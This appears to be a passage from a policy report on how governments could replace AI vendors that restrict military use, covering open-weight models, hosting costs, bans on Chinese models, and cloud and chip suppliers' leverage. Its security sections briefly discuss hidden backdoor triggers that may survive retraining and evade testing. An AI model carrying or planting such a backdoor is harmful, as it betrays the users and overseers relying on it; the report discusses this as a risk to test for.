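To enforce that ban, DeepSeek would first have to find out about the military use, which is difficult if the work is classified. It would then need a legal claim, and Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that developers have a good one. A licence of this kind normally works by permitting something that would otherwise infringe copyright. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't cover model weights, which a court could regard as purely functional. If so, nobody needs the licence's permission. The developer could argue instead that the user had agreed to a contract, but some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright doesn't protect.

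When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sought damages or a court order over such terms, even against people who used open image models to make sexual pictures of others without consent. The two would prefer that statutes distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones.

The article is about users in general, and a state is a harder opponent than most. A developer's case against a state would probably come before that state's own judges, who might hesitate to order soldiers to stop using a program. A foreign developer would have even less chance of stopping them.

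A restrictive licence can still affect companies that work for the government. Kimi K3's licence requires a business to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it sells access to models and its group takes in more than $20 million a year. A ministry that runs K3 on its own machines isn't selling access, so the clause probably doesn't apply to it. But a large cloud company that hosted K3 for the ministry would need Moonshot's consent, which Moonshot could refuse.

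### What the government has to supply

The weights are only a set of files. To get useful work from them, a government also needs:

- chips and a building with enough power to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that Moonshot recommends linked groups of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3;
- engineers to keep the service running and connect it to the government's data;
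- security checks on the model itself as well as on the computers around it;
- fine-tuning on the government's own material, if the model doesn't handle that material well enough already;
- updates, which no vendor is obliged to deliver. The government has to find the next good model, test it and repair the prompts and agents that it breaks.

Claude relied on Palantir's platform and Amazon's cloud for similar support on the classified networks. Fortune (2026) compares such services to the radios and runways that a warplane depends on.

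The security checks are the hardest item to finish. An opinion article, Federal News Network's *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), argues that open weights let a government test for bias and enforce its rules of engagement. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) is more cautious. Developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and later training steps, and a Chinese model may deny the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Retraining can correct the behaviour testers checked but leave in place a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A government that holds the weights can test them for as long as it likes, and no vendor can change the model between tests, but the government can't try every possible trigger.

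### The cost of serving 1.7 million people

To estimate the cost, suppose the Pentagon offered Kimi K3 to all 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil, and one in five sent it 20 requests on each of 250 working days. If each request used 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the total would be 13.6 billion input tokens and 3.4 billion output tokens per working day.

Willison found seven companies offering K3, most of them charging $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices the department would pay about $92,000 a day, or $23 million a year.

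Secret work can't go to an ordinary commercial host, so the next estimate is for government-owned machines. The per-chip figures below come from Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs a power supply of 130 to 180 megawatts. NVIDIA lists 104 billion of the model's parameters as active for each token, which saves computation, but the chips still have to hold the whole model in memory.

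| Item | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest hour | One-fifth of the day's traffic (assumed) | About 190,000 tokens written per second |
| Groups of 64 chips | 20,000 tokens per second each (assumed) | 10 |
| Chips, with a complete backup | 20 groups | 1,280 |
| Purchase | $30,000 to $50,000 per chip | $38 million to $64 million |
| Purchase per year | Four years of use (assumed) | $10 million to $16 million |
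| Electricity per year | 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (price assumed) | $1.5 million to $2 million |
| Staff per year | 60 people at $300,000 each (assumed) | $18 million |
| Total per year | | About $29 million to $36 million |

The total is roughly $17 to $21 a year for each registered user, excluding accreditation and secure buildings. Agents could raise it a lot because they use far more tokens than a person asking questions. Ten times the traffic would cost $230 million a year at the public prices. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system serving government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

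A small country with 17,000 users would need only one group of chips and a backup, which would cost about $4 million to $6 million. Finding a dozen engineers who can run them might be harder.

A government that prefers a closed model can keep an open one in reserve. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to store the weights themselves, own enough chips to run them and regularly practise switching to them. In the earlier invented example, the government lost 210 when its vendor suddenly withdrew. If the reserve model could do 80 percent of the closed model's work, the loss would fall to 42. With a one-in-ten chance of a withdrawal, the reserve would be worth up to about 17.

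### Adapting an open model

Most governments that want a model of their own start with an open one and fine-tune it on local material. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at less than $10 million per model. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on this approach, calls the result "practical sovereignty". It argues that after the first round an organisation can build each new version on its own previous one, depending less on the original developer each time.

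A government that keeps building on its own version of an open model misses the improvements in newer ones, unless it pays for equivalent training itself. *Thomson* suggests that further training can close any remaining gap with closed models and might let open models overtake some of the best. That is optimistic for general ability, because independent tests still show open models months behind, but it is more plausible for a narrow task on which the government has good data.

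The White House memorandum of June 2026 tells US national security agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source AI technologies" from a range of suppliers. The Pentagon's suppliers for its classified networks include Reflection, which Federal News Network describes as the source of open-weight models. In March, the Pentagon was reported to be developing alternatives to Claude. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, was talking about putting several models into "government-owned environments", according to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*, and the ones under discussion were OpenAI's and xAI's rather than the department's own. A closed model on a government's own computers is harder for the vendor to switch off, but the government still needs the vendor for the next version.

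China's armed forces can draw on domestic developers. Federal News Network says that companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu AI are becoming part of a military ecosystem that covers surveillance, target recognition, war-gaming and command and control. The article gives no budgets and no evidence of how well the systems work. DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows military use, while enforcing the older V3 terms against the military would require DeepSeek to sue its own country's army.

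Adapted models may matter most for autonomous weapons. Defense One (2026) points out that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok all need a cloud connection, which makes them unreliable for troops and unusable in future autonomous weapons. OpenAI has presented its reliance on the cloud as a safeguard. An open model small enough to run on the weapon itself does not need a connection, so an army could build on one without asking the companies behind those four models.

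### Paying a national developer

A government that wants more control than fine-tuning gives it can finance a domestic company or consortium. The figures here come from Woodward and Rogoyski and cover entire national AI programmes, not only the models.

| Country | Money | Computing power | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | Framework for a five-gigawatt campus | Falcon, with open weights |
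| Saudi Arabia | More than $100 billion planned | Target of 2.2 gigawatts | Arabic-language models |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion for public computing, £500 million to back domestic firms | Isambard-AI, about 5 megawatts | Open-weight national model due in late 2026 |
| India | No total given | Supercomputer financed by the Emirates | Sarvam's models for Indian languages, used in health and education |

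India's programme has produced something useful with relatively few resources because it focused on languages that the market leaders neglect. None of the four has produced a model that competes with the leaders across the full range of tasks.

A national developer is still a vendor, and its managers or staff could object to a use just as Anthropic's did. A government has more influence over a domestic company, but it should also get a copy of the weights and the right to keep using them. According to the preprint *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Germany's Aleph Alpha designed its models for government clients who wanted to audit the weights and keep their data in the country. France's Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a round led by ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker. The preprint attributes Mistral's European backing to worries about depending on closed foreign models.

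National programmes can also replace a company's conditions with a foreign government's. The Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for their partnership, and they still use American chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank whose index Woodward and Rogoyski use, found that about 70 percent of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

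### Training a frontier model in state hands

Woodward and Rogoyski find that no state other than the United States and China is on a credible path to developing frontier AI independently. Training runs alone may cost $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, and its chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of development costs, and a ministry would have to compete for them with companies that pay extremely well.

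Britain's Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The European Union hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI and build four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. SpaceX's AI business already has about 550,000 newer chips in one data centre, Colossus 2.

The United States could pay for a frontier model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* puts American defence spending above $1 trillion for 2026, and a $5 billion cluster would be about 0.5% of that. The June memorandum also allows agencies to develop AI internally when "security or mission limitations" rule out a commercial product, and officials could argue that a vendor's ban on a use they need is such a limitation. The memorandum ordered a plan for secure government computing facilities within 90 days and told the Energy Department to develop national security uses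 of AI through a programme called the Genesis Mission. But it doesn't commit anyone to training a frontier model, and it envisages partnerships with private companies. Even with the money, a government laboratory would start without the practical knowledge leading companies have built up.

### Do the weights give a government control?

Jared Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (March 2026) makes the fullest case that governments can rely on open-weight models. Grogan argues that open weights remove three risks of depending on a closed vendor, which can change its policies, run out of money, or employ people who can't get security clearance. Officials can copy an open-weight model to a network with no outside connection, train it further on secret data and use it without the developer's knowledge. He concludes that a government should want good open-weight models to exist and domestic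 companies to make them. He sees an irrevocable licence to use a closed model as an attempt to get the same control by contract.

Grogan is largely right about permission. He overstates the point when he writes that open models have no usage policy to override, since DeepSeek's older licence had one. But a developer would struggle to enforce such a policy against a state.

He is less convincing on capability. His main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, which he says matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million, when Amodei had predicted training runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. That shows how cheaply a developer can reach a level of capability that another has already reached. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level about every eight months. But the cost of the leading runs has grown by a factor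 of 2.4 a year since 2016, or 3.5 a year since 2020.

Suppose a state can spend a tenth of what the leaders spend on a training run. The cost of matching today's best model would fall to a tenth after about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait. By then, if the trend continued, the leaders would be spending 7 to 16 times as much as they do now, and the state still couldn't afford to train models like their newest ones.

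Copying the best open-weight model involves a lag of months instead of years. A state therefore has little reason to train a general model from scratch as long as somebody keeps publishing good ones. But it controls only the models it already has. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing their next generation of models, and Washington has considered restricting the Chinese models now available.

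Grogan says that OpenAI's gpt-oss, available since August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, had already solved the government's problem with vendor control. Yet six months after its release, the Pentagon was threatening to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. It then replaced Claude mostly with other closed models. Officials evidently wanted something gpt-oss did not give them, probably better performance or help from a vendor's engineers.

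Grogan also expects secret government systems, trained on classified data, to become the most capable AI. He acknowledges that he infers this from the value of such data and can't document it. A month after he wrote, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, which suggests that the agency had nothing better of its own, at least for cyber work.

### Which governments have this escape

| Government | Run a large open model | Develop a national model | Keep up with the frontier |
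|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, for billions of dollars and with experts from industry |
| China | Yes | Yes, and its companies already publish them | Perhaps, through the same companies |
| Britain, Japan, the Emirates and the larger EU states | Yes | Yes, but behind the leaders | No |
| States with small budgets and few engineers | With outside help | By fine-tuning an open model | No |

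For the routine parts of mass surveillance, which don't need a frontier model, the first column is enough.

But a government that lost access to the most capable closed models couldn't yet break into well-defended systems as effectively with open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites, Kimi K3 never managed the hardest kind of exploit, running code of its choice, while the most capable closed models averaged about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from them, but an intelligence agency with a special agreement might not.

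Many smaller states won't run the largest open models themselves. An association of American technology start-ups, quoted by Woodward and Rogoyski, expects most users to reach models of this size through specialised cloud providers, which can check who is using them and set limits. A government that relies on such a provider needs the provider's permission instead of the developer's.

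## How do security and origin rules narrow the choice of vendors?

The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and the United States has begun to ban Chinese AI from government computers. These bans rule out models the government could have used without any Western company's consent. Together with rules on ownership and security approval, they leave the Department of War with about three developers near the frontier that will supply AI for classified work on its terms.

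### From eleven developers to three

No official list of frontier developers exists, so the starting pool is a judgment. A reasonable pool for late 2026 has eleven companies that train large general-purpose models. Five are American (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX) and six are Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.ai). ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that US security agencies linked all six Chinese companies to large-scale copying from American models.

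| Filter for classified work | Removed | Reason | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 11 |
| Country of origin | DeepSeek | Statutory ban | 10 |
| Country of origin | Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun, Z.ai | Chinese, and not among the department's suppliers | 5 |
| Ownership | Nobody | No sign of control by an adversary | 5 |
| Accreditation | Meta | Not among the suppliers for classified networks | 4 |
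| "Any lawful use" | Anthropic | Kept two restrictions | 3 |

The ban on DeepSeek comes from the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the text. The act gave the defence secretary 30 days to require the removal of any AI developed by DeepSeek, by the investment firm High Flyer, or by companies that High Flyer funds or owns at least 20% of. Contractors may not use such AI in their work for the department either.

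For other Chinese developers, the act told the secretary only to "consider" issuing guidance against models that he thinks endanger national security. The other five companies are excluded in practice because none of them is on the War Department's list of eight suppliers for its classified networks.

The ownership filter is meant to catch companies that operate outside an adversary country but answer to it. The act lets the secretary exclude AI from a company under Chinese ownership, control or influence if nobody has dealt with the risk. None of the five American developers appears to be such a company. But a check on who owns the vendor would miss an American company selling a model built on a Chinese one. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot.

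Meta fails the accreditation filter because it isn't on the list of eight, though it could presumably join if it wanted the work and its models passed the checks. Anthropic passes this filter because Claude was cleared for classified work before the dispute, but it fails the last one, Hegseth's purchasing policy, which is not based on any statute. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) notes that the president's June order on AI and cybersecurity left vendors' own bans on military use valid, though the order may make them harder to maintain.

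The remaining vendors are Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. The department's other five suppliers mainly host other companies' models or, like Nvidia and Reflection, offer open-weight ones. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Nvidia backs Reflection, so the two are not fully independent.

### Which rules are in force?

| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | Enacted | DeepSeek in Pentagon systems and contracts |
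| Section 6604 of the same act | Enacted | DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' systems |
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | In force since July | Civilian agencies, except their national security systems |
| GSA's clause on language models | In force since 19 October | A preference for American systems in GSA contracts |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Apparently not enacted | AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
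| Defence act for 2027 | Passed by the House, stalled in the Senate | Faster approval of AI models, among much else |

The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would extend the ban on one company to AI models from four countries. According to Profit by Pakistan Today's *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to ban Chinese AI from federal use* (2025), a federal council would keep a list of models from those countries, and executive agencies could not buy or use them without an exemption. A developer could have its model removed from the list by proving that no foreign adversary controlled it. The general ban evidently didn't exist yet on 20 November 2026, when one of the bill's sponsors, John Moolenaar, and another House committee chairman were still urging the government to extend its restrictions beyond DeepSeek.

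The 2027 defence act may change the approval process before it changes the rules on origin. The House bill contains a framework for approving AI models and adding them to the department's platforms faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The House passed the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, a week after the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House text with a Senate committee's.

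The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Congress set no minimum scores, so the department will decide how many vendors the framework excludes. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that this timetable is fast enough for a market where companies release new frontier models many times a year.

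GSA's final clause is less strict about origin than its March draft. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it requires contractors to maximise their use of systems developed and run in the United States. They must also disclose whether anyone modified a model to meet a foreign government's requirements. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that prime contractors need not pass down the foreign-control terms for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. The exemption does not cover models released with only their weights.

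### The "unbiased" requirement

President Trump ordered agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order does not exclude any vendor from classified work. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the budget office's December 2025 guidance exempts national security systems and models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences. For other purchases, the guidance prohibits no particular model but requires vendors to explain how they built and trained their models.

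In its final clause, GSA mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government still reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop (*‘Hallelujah’*) that officials could use such vague wording to reject vendors whose content they considered ideological. If Anthropic refused a civilian use, the clause would give officials who had already called it "woke" a second ground for dropping it.

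### Giving up the models nobody can withhold

When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, it objected mostly to the company's online service. DHS said that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the authorities could demand it, and collects personal information when people open accounts. Researchers had also found serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. An agency that runs the published weights on its own closed network avoids all three problems because its data stays on that network.

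The order nevertheless covers products that other companies build with DeepSeek's models. DHS can defend this because it also fears flaws in the models themselves, and testers can't rule out a hidden trigger. The House report of 20 November adds that more capable Chinese models may acquire functions that ordinary security checks miss. Testers face the same difficulty with any model the government didn't train itself, including an American one, though the Chinese state has a stronger motive than OpenAI to plant something in a US agency's software.

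The bans matter little while American companies are willing to sell. If they all refused a particular use, the government would have to rely on American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron. The House investigation concluded that the United States lacks domestic open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they use Chinese models. A federal agency under a general ban could not, so it would have fewer substitutes than those companies.

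Private companies' use of these models shows that they work well in ordinary business, but not that they are safe for secret work. For routine surveillance, an older American open-weight model may be good enough. The bans therefore strengthen a joint refusal mainly in work that needs a model close to the best available, such as some cyber operations.

### What happens after a vendor is excluded

When the department excluded Anthropic, it lost an alternative vendor for every use except those Anthropic had refused, for which Claude was never available. If Google one day objected to a cyber operation that Anthropic would support, the department could turn to only two other frontier developers instead of three.

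Suppose, using invented figures, that the department needs 100 units of computing on classified networks and each of four vendors can supply 40. No vendor is pivotal, because if one leaves, the other three can supply 120. If the department punishes one vendor by excluding it, the remaining three can still meet its needs, but losing another would leave only 80 units. Each remaining vendor is then pivotal and can ask for higher prices or better terms.

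American vendors may not dare to use their power to refuse government demands, because they now know that a company that sets limits can be excluded under the same law as a Chinese one. The government excluded Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and used the act against DeepSeek four months later. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* explains that the act divides the power to issue such orders among Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence, and that the Director issued the first one, against Acronis.

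Other vendors have more reason to fear exclusion if they depend on government customers. Anthropic went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker, so a company with enough private business can evidently survive exclusion. Smaller firms are more exposed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption. An integrator that built its product on Claude has to rebuild it or leave government work, which could leave the government with fewer integrators to choose from as well as fewer models.

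### Europe and China

If a European government accepted only European models, none of the same eleven developers would qualify. It would have to use a developer further from the frontier, such as Mistral, or adapt someone else's open weights. European governments have mostly expressed independence as a preference, as when Germany and France declined to adopt Maven for their own forces.

The EU attaches firmer conditions to some of its funding. Its 2025 SAFE regulation provides loans for joint arms purchases. For certain products, including AI, contractors must be free to change the design without restrictions from outside countries or companies, and must have the legal right to replace restricted components. Like Hegseth's policy, this is meant to keep outsiders from limiting what an army can do with its equipment, but it relies on the right to replace parts and doesn't require every supplier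 to accept every lawful use.

A domestic-only rule would leave China with six of the eleven vendors, more than it would leave the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a directive known as Document 79 told state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. American companies also restrict sales to China, as Anthropic did when it cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Another refusal by an American vendor would therefore have little effect on a Chinese ministry that already uses Chinese models.

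China may also restrict which AI models other countries can get. KSAT's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports that in October China proposed limits on exporting certain advanced AI models. If the limits cover published weights, governments that count on the next Chinese release would lose access to it, even if their own rules allow its use. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also demanded that the US revoke the DeepSeek order and promised "all necessary measures" to protect China's interests.

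### How firm are the rules?

Most of these rules let officials make exceptions. Civilian agencies can ask to keep a DeepSeek product if removing it would harm a critical mission. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that they need a "compelling justification" and that the cybersecurity agency CISA decides whether to grant the request. The secretary of homeland security must review the order every year. The No Adversarial AI Act would let Congress or the White House budget office grant exemptions.

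The Pentagon's exceptions are broader. Under section 1532, the secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, counterterrorism, "mission critical functions" or "other operational military activities supporting national security". These categories cover a large part of a defence department's work. He must take the steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk, but the section requires no one else's consent.

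The bans therefore bind a programme manager much more firmly than they bind the secretary. The NSA used Anthropic's Mythos while the department was excluding the company, which shows that officials will keep a model they value despite a general rule against its maker. Mythos was an American product, though, and a secretary who put a Chinese model on a secret network would have to defend the choice to a Congress where both parties want tighter bans. Engineers would also need time to examine and install the model, and in an emergency that delay could be a bigger obstacle than the law.

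If every American vendor refused a use that the government badly wanted, Hegseth could sign a waiver for DeepSeek. He might not need one for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, because the statute leaves the treatment of other Chinese developers to his judgment.

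## Do cloud and chip suppliers have more power to refuse?

A model runs on chips that one company designed and another made, usually in a data centre that belongs to a third. Some of these companies have far fewer rivals than Anthropic, but the ones with the fewest rivals are also the furthest from the government's use of AI. A cloud company can stop a service within minutes, while a chip maker can only refuse to sell more chips.

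### From chip-making machines to models

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. Chip factories, above all TSMC's in Taiwan, use these machines to make processors that companies such as Nvidia design. Cloud companies buy the processors in huge numbers and rent out access to them.

| Layer | Main suppliers | What they can withhold | When an existing user feels it |
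|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML alone, for the most advanced kind | New machines, parts and repairs | Probably after years, as chip output falls |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Future production | After months or years |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, then AMD, Google and Amazon | Future chips, software updates, support | As old chips fail or become too few |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with 61% of the market | Accounts, storage, computing | At once, on the company's ordinary cloud |
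| Models | Eleven developers near the frontier | Access, permission, the next version | At once online, later if the government holds a copy |

Synergy Research Group estimated the cloud market at $167.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026. About a third of that was for AI-specific services, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives Synergy's market share figures for the smaller companies. The last column shows which of them are among the Pentagon's eight suppliers for classified networks.

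| Company | Share of world cloud market | On the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 19% | Yes |
| Google | 16% | Yes |
| Oracle | 4% | Yes |
| Alibaba | 4% | No |
| SpaceX | 3% | Yes |
| CoreWeave | 2% | No |
| Anthropic | 2% | No |

These shares cover all cloud computing, and a company's share of AI work or government contracts may be quite different. Still, the Pentagon seems to have at least as much choice among clouds as among models, since the four largest American clouds are all on its list and only three frontier developers accept its terms for classified work. The argument that clouds have more power because there are fewer of them is stronger for other governments. Alibaba is the only company in the table that isn't American, so a state that distrusts both the United States and China would have to choose from much smaller providers.

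The layers also overlap. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models, and it now sells its chips to other data centre operators. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time that quarter. As model developers acquire their own computing, they depend less on a separate cloud company's willingness to supply them.

### Why a chip maker's refusal is slow and blunt

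Chips keep working after the sale, so a chip maker's refusal to sell takes effect slowly. Suppose a government owns 1,000 accelerators, bought evenly over the past four years, and each lasts four years. If the maker stops selling to it today, the government loses about 2% of them in the first month. It still has 750 after one year and 500 after two, so its capacity over the two years is on average a quarter lower than it is today. Chips often last longer than four years, so the decline could be slower.

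A government that wants to expand would notice sooner. If it had planned to own 1,500 chips after a year, it would have only half that many, though it could rent the rest from a cloud company or buy them through a reseller.

Chip suppliers also can't easily limit a refusal to one customer. Agencies mostly get their accelerators inside servers built by other companies, or rent them from a cloud. To keep its chips from one ministry, Nvidia would need promises from all those companies and a way to check that they kept them. ASML is further removed because it sells to chip factories. To deprive a single government of chips, it would have to stop supplying TSMC, which would also hurt TSMC's other customers. Neither Nvidia nor ASML could easily allow translation while forbidding surveillance, since a chip does much the same arithmetic for both.

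The balance of power changes over a decade. No other company can replace ASML, and building a rival would take far longer than any of the periods in the earlier examples. ASML is probably the clearest pivotal supplier in the chain, but its power is useful mainly against a country's entire chip industry. When such companies have cut off a country, governments have usually ordered them to.

### What a cloud company can reach

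*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates the technical feasibility of cutting off a customer's account as high, because the cloud company controls the hardware both physically and through its management software. Blocking a particular model is not currently possible unless the company looks at the customer's code or data. A cloud company can therefore close an intelligence unit's account, but it can't readily let the unit keep translating documents while stopping it from profiling people.

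Even the power to close an account depends on where the machines are. In an ordinary data centre, an employee can suspend a customer remotely. On an isolated secret network, the company would need people with security clearance to shut the service down from inside, in view of the government they were refusing. If the government owns the machines and only bought the software, the company may have no service to shut down.

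### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* (Abraham, 2025) reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit roughly equivalent to the NSA, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian also found that Microsoft had built a customised version of Azure for the unit. Lawfare dates the arrangement to 2022. Three sources in the unit told the Guardian that officers used the recordings to prepare air strikes and identify targets in Gaza, according to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*.

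Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military. In May, Microsoft (2025) said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the defence ministry had broken its terms. The company also admitted that it couldn't see the ministry's government cloud, which other providers supported, or what customers did with its software on their own machines.

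On 15 August Microsoft opened a formal review with the law firm Covington & Burling. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled services used by a unit of the ministry. He said the reviewers had read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages without opening the ministry's files. These records showed that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services. Smith said this supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, and he thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from getting itself.

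Microsoft cut only specified subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. It kept its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Smith didn't announce an end to the ministry's other contracts.

By then the recordings had probably left the Dutch data centre. CBS News, citing the Guardian's sources, reported that the centre had held as much as 8,000 terabytes and that the data appeared to have left the country within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions, so the destination is unconfirmed.

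The transfer speed is plausible. A single connection of 100 gigabits per second could carry 8,000 terabytes in about seven and a half days, and four could do it in less than two. Software that analyses the recordings takes longer to rebuild, so losing AI services may have hurt the unit more than losing storage did.

Microsoft could have suspended the account the day the article appeared, which might have kept the unit from retrieving its recordings. But it would have been acting on a newspaper report about a customer its own review had cleared three months earlier. A cloud company that treats its customers fairly gives them time to leave, and other customers would be wary of one that didn't.

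Smith's account also shows that the company could learn little by itself. A supplier can't tell from large storage bills what a customer is storing. The company's first review missed an arrangement that had reportedly existed for three years, and the second succeeded with help from journalists whose sources were outside the company.

Microsoft had more control when its own staff did the work. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help to find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. Microsoft could judge each request before acting on it, which a company renting out storage can rarely do.

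### The Nimbus contract

Google and Amazon agreed in 2021 to supply Israel's government with cloud computing and AI under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. Israel placed two strict demands in the deal, according to Misbar (2025), which cites leaked Finance Ministry documents that the Guardian obtained, including the final version of the contract. One demand forbids the companies from restricting how Israel uses their products. It applies even when the use breaches the companies' terms of service, according to a +972 investigation republished by JFJFP, a British campaign group.

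The clause has a similar purpose to Hegseth's "any lawful use" language. As reported, it also protects Israel against a cloud company switching off the account. Amazon or Google could still do so, but the company would be breaking the contract and might owe Israel damages.

Google has said publicly that ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service. Any such agreement may have little effect if the contract stops Google from enforcing the terms.

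The other demand concerns foreign courts, which might order Google, for example, to hand over Israeli data and forbid it to tell Israel. The contract reportedly requires the company to signal such an order by paying a sum that matches the dialling code of the country whose court issued it. According to The Wire, an American order would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels (+1) and an Italian one 3,900 (+39). Both companies have denied evading any legal obligations.

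Israel evidently saw that a state using a foreign cloud depends on the supplier's home government as well as on the supplier. It could bargain with Google over usage terms but not with an American judge, so it asked to be warned about court orders.

The two cases show that a supplier's power to refuse depends heavily on its contract. Microsoft described its relationship with the defence ministry as a standard commercial one, bound by its ordinary terms, and it was able to enforce those terms. If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon, it left a supplier that had kept its usage restrictions for one that had reportedly given them up, though the reports don't establish that Nimbus would cover the unit's account. EFF, the digital rights group, urged Google and Amazon to do at least what Microsoft had done, but under the leaked clause that would be a breach of contract.

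### Cloud companies as overseers of AI

Heim and colleagues propose that governments use cloud companies much as they use banks to detect money laundering. The cloud company would have four jobs:

- keeping models and data secure;
- recording who uses large amounts of computing;
- checking that customers' declarations match what their machines are doing;
- cutting off customers who break the rules.

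The proposal targets companies that train or run frontier models, and it relies on information cloud companies mostly already have. Bills show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Power use and network traffic help distinguish training from other work. In one set of experiments, software told ten kinds of AI jobs apart with 95 percent accuracy.

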